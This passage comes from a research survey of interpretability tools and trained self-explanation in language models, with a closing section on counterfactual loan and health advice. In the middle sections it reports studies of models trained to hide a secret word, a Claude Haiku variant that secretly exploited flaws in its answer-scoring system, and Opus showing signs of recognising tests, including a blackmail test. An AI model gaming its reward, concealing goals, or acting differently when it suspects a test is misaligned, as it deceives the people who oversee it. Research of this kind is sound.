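The experiment supports the claim about the rabbit but does not test the rest of the description. The description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which was not in the prompt. That line appears in both versions, so it should mostly cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other. The rhyme would probably have changed in the same way whether the line was true or false.

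A second experiment avoids the objection that a direction built from the word "mouse" simply makes a model write "mouse". The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and added the resulting direction at a single position in the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't name any odd number, so the description seems to have captured something that Opus used to choose. However, the behaviour itself changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Opus.

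### Predicting the effect of an edit

Each of these experiments tested one claim that the researchers had picked. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used CHIVE's claims about the effects of prompt edits to test whether descriptions of internal activations help in general.

A language model, the predictor, reads a transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also call one tool up to five times. Depending on the tool, it can ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, or choose up to 32 positions per call and receive either an NLA description or the 15 most active labelled features at each.

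The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
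| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and labelled features | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with claims about a second explained model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of calls and positions made no difference, and neither did leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings overnight. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the NLA, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

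The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Of 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, three (0.6%) had NLA descriptions that explicitly stated the cause. Searching the descriptions of every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-based predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

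The predictor, Opus, did use the NLA descriptions. Most of the answers that changed with them changed towards "no effect", so Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

In the tabloid headline about the *Gilligan's Island* star, replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped the charity story, but the NLA's description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. In an earlier run, the predictor treated this as evidence that the word didn't matter and lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20. A description can leave out a cause, so an omission is poor evidence that an edit will have no effect.

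In another case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions at that point were about generating examples of famous streamers. The predictor relied on those descriptions and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

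### Models with something to hide

The tools have done much better on models that researchers had trained to hide something. In one test, each model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents using an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help.

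These successes are compatible with the CHIVE result. The secret word stands out in a description because nothing in the conversation accounts for it. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt that the predictor can already see, and the predictor has to predict whether changing that part would matter. Denamganaï similarly argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only on questions that the transcript doesn't answer.

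Activations may also contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this as an explanation for two results from a test in which a judge decided from NLA descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The judge's score stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and giving the NLA activations from more layers and positions didn't help. Alternatively, the activations could contain the information in a form that current tools don't extract, or finding it could require tracing how one activation produces the next.

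### Suggesting causes and choosing between them

Another defence is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

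Karvonen, Ong and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary for this. They wrote descriptions of the Russian case and three other behaviours from the NLA paper, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for five possible explanations, ten times each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if a language model can easily list the likely causes, choosing between them is the harder job, and the CHIVE comparison measures how well that is done. The case for the tool is stronger when nobody has noticed a problem yet, since agents can search its descriptions of many transcripts for anything strange.

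### Questions with no edit to run

The CHIVE comparison let the predictor read activations but not change them. This excludes the kind of experiment that produced the mouse, and that experiment is the best evidence so far for NLA descriptions. The restriction makes sense because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment it was supposed to predict. But it means the result applies only when someone reads the descriptions without also changing the activations.

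It also means that good predictions would have had little practical use here, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and count the answers. The researchers acknowledge this, and see the comparison as preparation for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Changing a prompt to look less like a test usually changes other things too.

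Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have partial evidence on that question. They searched NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations for signs that it knew it was being tested. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned a test in its output. In ordinary coding sessions, they appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. On all 11 evaluations where more realistic prompts were tried, the signs became less common or stayed as common as before. The signs became more common when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the activations, and less common when they subtracted it.

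These checks support comparing groups of transcripts, but not interpreting any single transcript. In a test that tempted Opus to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness of the test less often than Opus's written answers did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to Opus's statements about being tested did not mention testing.

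## Training models to report what interventions show

The training data for activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders contained no correct answers about causes. But correct answers are easy to collect for questions about the effect of a particular change. Anyone who can run the model being explained can remove a hint from its prompt and record what happens. Researchers have run tens of thousands of such experiments and trained language models to state the results, so that a trained model might report an outcome without anyone running the experiment.

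In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained open models of about 8 billion parameters to report what interventions show. They left the explained model unchanged and trained a copy of it, the explaining model, to answer questions about the original.

### Three tasks

The input-ablation task uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with a line such as "Hint: B" at the end. Suppose the explained model answers B with the hint, and C when a program removes the hint and runs the model again. The explaining model then receives the question with the hint and has to state how the answer would change without it. The correct reply is that the most likely output would change to C. If the explained model had answered B both times, the correct reply would be that the output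 would remain B. The explaining model isn't given either answer, so it has to predict both.

For activation patching, the model being explained completes "Paris is the capital of" from a short list of options. The researchers take the activations for "Rome" from a run on "Rome is the capital of", average them over a block of eight or nine layers, and insert the average at "Paris" in the same layers. The explaining model receives the Paris sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted activation, and must state whether the answer would change and to what. A patch has no effect at most positions but nearly always changes the answer at a few, so the researchers balanced the data to prevent the explaining model from scoring well just by learning which positions matter.

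In the third task, the explaining model describes which inputs activate a given feature of a sparse autoencoder. This task involves no intervention. Its training answers are existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database, and have the weaknesses of such labels.

All three tasks use the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\bigl(T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\bigr)\bigr]$$

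Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the explained model, $q$ is a question about it, and $T(\mathcal{M}, q)$ is the sentence that states what the experiment found (or the feature's label). The probability that the explaining model gives to that sentence is $p_{\mathcal{E}}$. If the sentence is "would change to C", a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and 0.9 gives 0.11. For the two intervention tasks, the explaining model can lower the loss only by matching the experiments, not by sounding convincing.

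### How accurate the reports are

The table shows the percentage of new cases in which the whole reply was correct, including the new answer if there was one.

| Explained model | Explaining model | Patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 48.6 | 63.8 |
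| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 3.2 | 8.1 |

Training greatly improves models' predictions of their own behaviour, as expected given how poor those predictions are without it. Part of the gain on hints has a simple explanation. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on two thirds of the test questions, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it could improve a good deal just by learning that it usually follows hints. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trained copy also named the right letter in 90.6% of cases.

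The patching scores are weaker evidence that the explaining model reads activations. When the researchers withheld the inserted activation, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, although nothing else in the prompt shows that the patch came from a sentence about Rome. Most of the score must come from general patterns in how Qwen responds to patches.

A language-model judge compared each feature description with the feature's existing label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, compared with 70.3 for Qwen and 58.5 for copying the label of the most similar known feature. Some of the labels were wrong. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than", but its label mentioned computational and algorithmic processes. The trained model described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts" and got no credit. The researchers read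 100 answers that had scored zero and attributed only about 27 to mistakes by the explaining model.

### Training on behaviour nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues wanted more varied training data than hint tests provide, since each test has one planted line and four possible answers. They took their data from CHIVE's investigations of odd behaviour in real conversations. After a model's own answer, a follow-up message describes an edit to the prompt and asks whether the edit would change the behaviour, and the model learns to answer yes or no.

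They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 of these questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Claude Opus had run the investigations for the small model, so any improvement might have come from imitating Opus. They had the large model investigate itself to rule this out.

Both models improved substantially on behaviours that were not in the training data, including some from Petri, an automated testing tool that had supplied no training conversations. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations with no special training. The trained models came within 0.03 of its score for ranking true claims above false ones. Before the quality filters were applied, they scored slightly higher than Opus (by 0.015 and 0.033), mainly on claims about vague causes. This is a good result for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a developer could get roughly the same predictions by asking Opus.

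The training also carried over to hints, which is more surprising because the researchers had not trained for them. In one test, a user describes a moral dispute from Reddit and adds an opinion about who was in the wrong. In the other, an MMLU question comes with a hint such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each model said its response would change if the hint were removed. A perfect model would score 100% in the "mattered" columns and 0% in the others.

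| Model answering | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | MMLU cue mattered | MMLU cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

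Before training, the small model always reported that the cue had affected its answer, and the large model hardly ever did. After training, the small model distinguished opinions that had changed its answer from those that hadn't fairly well, but it still reported an effect for half of the MMLU cues that had none. The large model still missed 89% of the opinions that had changed its verdict. Its probabilities separated the cases better than its yes-or-no answers did, so a lower threshold for answering "yes" would help.

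Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The models were trained to write full investigation reports, like the one on `randomNum`, with causes, rejected ideas and measured rates. The large model improved from 59% to 68% correct at naming the cue when, and only when, it had mattered, compared with 64% for Opus. The small model did not improve. After training, it named the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% where it hadn't.

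The researchers also gave these explanations to five observer models, which predicted the effects of edits on new behaviours. The untrained models' explanations made no difference. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones worse at predicting, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about edits, and these claims were often wrong.

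The training target probably encourages this. The agent that wrote the `randomNum` report had measured the error rates it reported, but a model that learns to write similar reports has to produce similar figures without running anything.

For behaviours with a single clear trigger, explanations mentioned the trigger more often after training. Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline generated both the training data and the test.

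### The dispute over privileged access

The trained Qwen model's 83.4% score on hints could come entirely from what it learned about Qwen from its training data. Researchers usually test for privileged access by training two models on identical data about one of them. If that model then predicts its own behaviour better than the other model predicts it, it must have used information that isn't in the data.

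By this test, Li and colleagues found privileged access in every comparison between Qwen and Llama. On hints, Qwen predicted itself 25 points better than Llama predicted it, and Llama predicted itself 7 points better than Qwen predicted it. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on the same two models, using 23,944 of CHIVE's questions about each, and found no advantage in either direction.

They suggest two reasons for the difference. The effect may be fragile, since Felix Binder and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment they copied, found no effect on hints with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Or more varied questions may need more training data, because both models have to learn how the explained model generally behaves before inside information can help.

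The designs also differ in ways that could matter:

| | Li and colleagues' hint task | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Remove one planted hint | Thousands of different edits |
| Explained model's original answer | Hidden | Shown |
| Behaviour | One letter | How often free-text answers do something |
| Required reply | Whether the answer changes, and to what | Yes or no |

On the hint task, a copy of Qwen can find the answer by ignoring the hint and redoing the question, since it will usually make the same mistakes as the original. Llama would need Qwen's wrong answer to that particular question, which it can't learn from examples about other questions. The copy's advantage fits the definition of privileged access, but it is a modest kind because the copy needs no insight into why the hint worked. This method is much harder to use with CHIVE, where the model would have to simulate many long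 answers to an edited prompt and estimate how many contain a certain error.

One way to check this would be to score the hint task only on questions that Qwen and Llama answer identically without a hint. Answering the question again would then help both equally, so any remaining advantage would have to come from Qwen's knowledge of how it reacts to hints. Showing Llama the answer that Qwen gave with the hint would remove another difference between the designs. Testing Karvonen and colleagues' second suggestion would mean training both models on increasing amounts of CHIVE data. If the suggestion is right, a gap between the models should eventually appear.

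On the feature-description task, Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, described that model's features as well as the model did itself (77.0 against 76.2). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but reached 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations lead to good descriptions. That seems right, and it means that any model that represents text in nearly the same way as the model being described shares the advantage on this task.

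### Do the reports keep up with the model?

Training a model to report on itself changes its behaviour, so its training examples gradually become out of date. Li and colleagues avoid this by treating the original model as the one to explain. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained model's reports describe the original model or the trained one.

Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answers A with a hint and B without it, so its training example states that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. Suppose also that after training on many such examples, Qwen answers B either way. A model that had only learned to repeat its training examples would still report a change, while one that describes its present behaviour would report none.

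To limit how far the behaviour drifts, the researchers add a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(e \mid q)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term trains the model to give the recorded explanation $e$ for question $q$. The second penalises differences between the model's probabilities for ordinary answers, $p(y \mid x)$, and the original model's, $p_0(y \mid x)$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

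The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat, and its reports mostly followed the drift. Guo and colleagues looked at cases where accurate reports would differ between the original and the trained model. In these cases, the trained model's reports matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral verdicts on stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals, where the cue was a role such as fiction writer. They call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further, and the reports described the original model better than the trained one.

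This is relevant to privileged access because the training data contain nothing about the new behaviour, so an outside model with the same data would have no basis for predicting it over the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues also checked that the new behaviour had not simply become easier for any model to predict.

To look for a mechanism, they then patched activations between pairs of questions with the same hint, one where the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't. Patches that shifted the answer also tended to shift the report, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. The model trained with the penalty seems to use some of the same computation for answering and for reporting.

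Given that shared computation, training on reports might have changed the behaviour to fit the reports, so that they match without the model having learned to describe anything. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* uses the term self-consistency for self-descriptions that accurately characterise a model's behaviour or mechanisms, which training can achieve by changing either the descriptions or what they describe. Li and colleagues even propose training models to behave as their explanations describe. But Guo and colleagues also added other training that changed the behaviour directly, and the reports changed to match without new examples. This is harder to explain as behaviour changing to fit reports.

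They are less sure about when coupling occurs. They propose that it requires the training examples to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour throughout training. Consistent with this, coupling appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, which is also when the drift shrank sharply. Examples from a different but similar model could also produce coupling. However, an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against the proposal, so other factors probably matter too.

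All of these tasks have a planted cue and a small set of possible outcomes. The same experiment with CHIVE's questions would provide more evidence about the dispute. Researchers could train Qwen on those questions, change its behaviour through unrelated training, and then repeat the edits. If Qwen had only learned facts about how it used to behave, its predictions would stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty on drift, which kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions.

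### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

These methods all question a model after it has answered. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead trained the reasoning that a model writes beforehand. They mainly used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With a planted cue, each round of training goes as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and run the model with and without it.
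2. Show a different language model, the simulator, the question with the cue and the reasoning and answer it produced. The simulator predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have gpt-oss-120b rewrite its reasoning to be open about the cue, and try again up to ten times.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

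The training doesn't discourage following the cue. A model can keep deferring to professors as long as it reports this in its reasoning when, and only when, it does so.

With planted cues, the simulator's score rose by 35 points. Hase and Potts also trained and tested the model on general questions, where the changed version might ask about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, or about the least instead of the most. On these questions, the score rose by 2 points. Karvonen and colleagues cite this as a warning that results on hints may overstate how well a method works in general.

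The warning is fair, but the two figures use different scales. The 2 points are ordinary accuracy. The 35 points are on the geometric mean of two rates:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \cdot (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects, and FPR is the share of other cues that it wrongly flags as influential. Suppose a cue changes 16% of answers, and the simulator has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 5%. If TPR rises to 90% and FPR stays the same, $G$ rises from 53.4% to 92.5%, but accuracy rises only from 84.6% to 94.2% because most answers never depended on the cue. The real contrast is therefore smaller than 35 to 2, though it is unlikely to disappear.

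Step 3 suggests why general questions are harder. With a cue, the model only has to add a sentence admitting that the cue influenced it, and typically about 90% of rewrites succeed. About half fail for general questions, where no single sentence would let the simulator predict the model's answer to a related question.

What the model learned about cues also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer, though it did carry over to new cues that recommend one. A model that could identify what had influenced it should be able to report both kinds of cue.

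### Telling the user what mattered

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested a model that had learned to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user influenced it. The reasoning distinguished influential suggestions from irrelevant ones fairly well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50. The final answer, which is all that most users read, scored exactly 0.50.

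The paper's own method, CREDIT, trains a model to add a line at the end of its answer. The line should name a piece of supplied information when, and only when, the answer depended on it. If a user suggests an answer and the model agrees, the user can then tell whether the model reached that answer independently or repeated the suggestion.

To measure dependence, the researchers remove the information and run the model four more times. Let $a$ be the original answer, $a_s$ the answer that the information supports, and $c$ the number of reruns that still give $a_s$. Then

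$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \le 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } a \ne a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3,\\ \text{not scored} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential pieces that the model credits and the share of non-influential pieces that it doesn't credit. A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the user or never does.

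For training, each model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer, and ends its response with a line beginning "RELIED ON". The program measures how the added material influenced the answer and corrects that line without changing the reasoning or answer. It then fine-tunes the model on the corrected response. The table shows the results for user suggestions.

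| Model | Score before | Score after | Influential suggestions missed, after | Others wrongly credited, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

On a larger set of questions, eleven frontier models that received only the instruction scored between 0.50 and 0.66, while the first three models in the table scored about 0.80 after training. Nine of the eleven reported being influenced by at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini reported being influenced by 71% of these, but also by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

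A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scores between 0.76 and 0.89, higher than the frontier models. It does well mostly because a model rarely gives a wrong answer that someone suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. But the rule is useless when the answer and the suggestion agree, which is when users need an explanation. On those answers alone, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82, so the models learned something the rule can't provide.

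Transfer to other sources depended on what the training covered. Qwen3-8B improved on two sources it had not trained on: information hidden in a question's metadata (0.51 to 0.75) and suggestions from people claiming expertise (0.68 to 0.79). It hardly improved on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone made it worse at crediting tools (0.72 to 0.53), because it had learned to credit the user or nobody. When a prompt contained two conflicting sources, both Qwen models credited another AI's answer in fewer than one in ten of the cases where that answer had been decisive.

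Some of the remaining errors may come from the measurement. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without any suggestion, the four reruns would label the suggestion influential in 5 cases out of 16, not influential in another 5, and leave 6 unscored. A report could match these labels only by chance. The models did make more errors on questions where they were unsure of the answer, but people who checked 100 errors questioned only 8 of the labels.

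More worryingly, the final line contradicts the reasoning more often after training. Models sometimes draft this line while reasoning, and the final version disagreed with the draft in 2% of these cases before training and 26% after. CREDIT corrects only the final line, so a user who can read the reasoning may find two different accounts of the same answer.

### When a trained report is worth having

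A trained report is a prediction of how a test would turn out, and how far a user can rely on it depends on how often the model's answers are influenced. Suppose suggestions determine 20% of a model's answers, and the model has Qwen3-8B's error rates after training. Its reports of no influence will be right about 96% of the time, but its reports that a suggestion influenced the answer will be right only about 61% of the time, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of answers that suggestions didn't affect.

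Reports are more useful when there are many possible tests than when someone could remove one hint and run the model again. Patching every position of a 500-word prompt in four blocks of layers takes at least 2,000 runs for each replacement text, and a trained model could pick out the few dozen patches most likely to matter. Someone would still have to run a random sample of the rest to look for effects that the model failed to predict.

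Zhou and colleagues still recommend that, in high-stakes settings, the model be rerun without each piece of information. They also warn that users may take "RELIED ON: none" as proof. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes settings a model's reports about itself "must always be validated" by more rigorous techniques.

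## Giving a tested change to a person as advice

A lender can easily test a proposed change to a refused application by running its model on the changed version. This shows what the model would have done, but it doesn't guarantee the applicant a loan. She first has to make the change in her own life, and the lender may not see her next application for months.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice to ask for a loan of 18 months instead of 48 could fail in this way even if somebody tested it. Interest aside, repaying £4,800 over 18 months costs £267 a month instead of £100. If the model also uses repayments as a share of income, a program that changes only the length of the loan leaves that share at its old value, and so tests an application that nobody could submit. The applicant also may not be able to afford £267 a month.

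### What else changes when the applicant acts

Suppose a lender approves applications that score at least 600 points. An applicant with £6,000 of credit-card debt scores 576, and each £100 less debt would add one point. A program finds that she would have reached 600 with £3,600 of debt, and running the lender's model confirms it. Researchers call this kind of advice recourse, meaning something a person can do to get a different decision.

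If she can spare £200 a month, she will have paid the £2,400 in a year. She could also pay it out of her savings today, but the model may count savings too. If every £100 of savings is worth half a point, she gains 24 points from the payment, loses 12 for the lower savings and ends up with 588.

Time also changes the inputs. *LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (Fredes Cáceres, 2024) gives the example of a degree, which is almost impossible to get without also getting older. The program should therefore test the application she will be able to submit after acting on the advice, with less in savings or a year added to her age. This requires information about how one input affects another, which the lender's model can't provide because it scores any combination of inputs, including ones no person could have.

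Some changes, such as becoming younger, are impossible for everyone. DiCE, a widely used program that searches for several different counterfactuals at once, lets a developer exclude these changes from the start. But excluding features doesn't help with changes that only some people can make. Two applicants may have identical data even though only one of them can ask her parents for £2,400.

### When the threshold moves

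Say the applicant pays off £200 a month. After eleven months, the lender has had more defaults than it expected and raises the required score to 620.

| | Card debt | Score | Score required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | £6,000 | 576 | 600 | Refused |
| Change tested that day | £3,600 | 600 | 600 | Approved |
| Second application, a year later | £3,600 | 600 | 620 | Refused |

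The counterfactual is still valid for the first decision, but it was fragile as advice because it was minimal. A minimal change takes the applicant exactly to the old threshold, so if the threshold rises at all, the applicant will be refused again despite a year of repayments. The change that best explains a refusal may therefore not be the best one to recommend.

A more ambitious target would have protected her. With a debt of £1,600 she would score 620, but paying down to that level at £200 a month would take 22 months instead of 12, which gives the lender more time to change the model again. The program can't test against a model that doesn't exist yet, but the lender could run the changes it recommended last year through this year's model and tell applicants how many would still lead to approval.

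The lender could also promise to judge her by the old threshold if she returns within a year with the lower debt and nothing else has got worse. The lender, which controls the rules, would then bear the risk of a rule change, but it would have to make some loans it no longer wants to make. If the lender doesn't want to promise anything, changes to the loan are safer to recommend than changes to the applicant's finances, because she can ask for a smaller loan the same afternoon, while the tested model is still in use.

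Whatever the lender decides, its letter should make clear what the program tested. It could write:

> On 3 March we ran your application again with a card debt of £3,600 instead of £6,000 and everything else unchanged. The result was an approval. We did not test what happens if you use your savings to reduce the debt. Our rules may change before you apply again.

"Reduce your card debt to £3,600 and you will qualify" is shorter and friendlier, but it presents the result of one run of the model on one day as a promise about the future.

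### Separating the calculation from the wording

A language model can write that letter, but another part of the system should work out the £3,600. TalkToModel (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) was an early system built on this principle. Its dialogue engine interprets a question asked in ordinary language, and a separate component computes the explanation for the reply. In the evaluations, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over existing systems for understanding a disease-prediction model, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. Both figures measure what people liked. A person who was going to act on the answers would also want to know how often the engine misunderstood the question, because the answer would then be wrong even if the calculation was correct.

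The wording can also be restricted. Leng, Liu and Ruiz explain restaurant recommendations in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*. Their language model receives only the restaurants and features that weighed most in the recommendation, and it must begin by listing which of them it will use. A program can compare this line with the permitted list, then delete it before the customer sees the text. This check is easy to run, but the model could list permitted evidence and then write something else, so the program should check the rest of the text too. Their simplest version uses a fixed template and no language model, which may be enough for a lender's letter about a single tested change.

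Advice usually takes more conversation than that, because people object to suggestions that don't suit them. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot that helps people lower their predicted risk of heart disease. A neural network trained on survey records of about 320,000 people makes the prediction. GPT-4 Turbo runs the conversation and can call on tools:

1. One tool screens each message for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the chatbot.
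2. Another runs the prediction model and has DiCE generate counterfactuals, changing only features that patients can influence, such as their weight.
3. The design guidelines add fixed rules that correct counterfactuals which make no practical sense.
4. They also have a language model judge whether the recommendation is practical for this patient.

The patient can reject a suggestion and ask for another, or propose a change and see the new risk score.

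The rules in the third step deal with recommendations that no doctor would pass on, such as when the search recommends less exercise for a young, overweight patient. But if the model's prediction does fall when the patient exercises less, someone responsible for the model needs to know, so the system should record what the rules remove. A counterfactual that the rules have altered is a new input, and its validity is unknown until the model has run on it. The same is true when the chatbot adapts a suggestion to a patient's objections, so the model has to run again after the last change to the advice.

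Thirty-four people tried the chatbot in the role of a sample patient. Of these, 28 correctly identified the main reasons for a predicted risk, 32 found ways to reduce it, and 30 worked out the effect of a specific change. Every participant had the chatbot, so these results don't show whether it worked better than the counterfactuals alone would have. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose making that comparison in a larger study.

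Fourteen of the participants had little or no experience with chatbots. The other twenty scored about 19% better on the tasks. The screen included charts on which users could change a value and see how the risk score changed. About 29% of the inexperienced users used these charts to check the recommendations, compared with 65% of the others. One participant trusted the application because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it." A lender can't count on applicants to catch its mistakes, and those who most need a correct letter may be the least likely to question it.

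A loan applicant wants the lender's decision to change, so a valid counterfactual at least addresses the applicant's goal. A heart-disease patient wants a healthier heart, and a change that lowers a model's prediction may have no effect on the disease.

### What a feasibility check by a language model is worth

Bhattacharya and colleagues read the conversations and found no invented or harmful answers, but they did not measure how often the feasibility judge was right, and its value depends on that. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposed changes are impractical, and the judge rejects 80% of these along with 10% of the practical ones. It passes 690 proposals, of which 60 are impractical, so the share of impractical advice falls from 30% to about 9%. If it rejects only 30% of the impractical ones, the share is still 25%, even though all the advice applicants see has passed the check.

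A judge can catch proposals that would be absurd for anyone with the applicant's data, like intensive outdoor running for an 80-year-old with a heart condition. But it has no information about the parents with £2,400. Asking the applicant is an easier and more reliable way to learn facts like that, provided the program then tests any change she says she can make.

Fredes Cáceres's thesis unintentionally includes an example of a language model checking its own reasoning and missing an error. He wanted to map which features affect which, so that a program could rule out impossible combinations, and he asked GPT-4 about the features in pairs. In one prompt, X was hours worked per week and Y was type of employer. GPT-4 reasoned sensibly that the employer affects the hours, but it swapped the two letters, so its final answer was that the hours affect the employer. He then asked in a second prompt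 whether the answer was consistent with the reasoning, and GPT-4 repeated the swapped letters and approved the answer.

This is only one exchange with an older model, but a feasibility judge would need to catch this kind of error, and GPT-4 missed it, perhaps because the reasoning sounded right. The answers also varied from run to run, so he repeated the whole process 15 times and averaged the results. Even then, the map couldn't separate direct effects from indirect ones. A lender could test its own judge by having debt advisers rate a few hundred proposals and comparing their ratings with the judge's.

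### Rebuilding a case from the summary

People often want more than one option, and a language model can summarise several counterfactuals for them. The summary may be invalid even if each counterfactual is valid. To test the summaries, Fredes Cáceres used what he calls a closed loop. GPT-4o reads the original case and a set of counterfactuals, lists the apparent causes, and writes advice. It then constructs a new case from the original data and the advice, without the counterfactuals, and a program runs the model being explained on the new case. The summary passes if that model gives the desired output.

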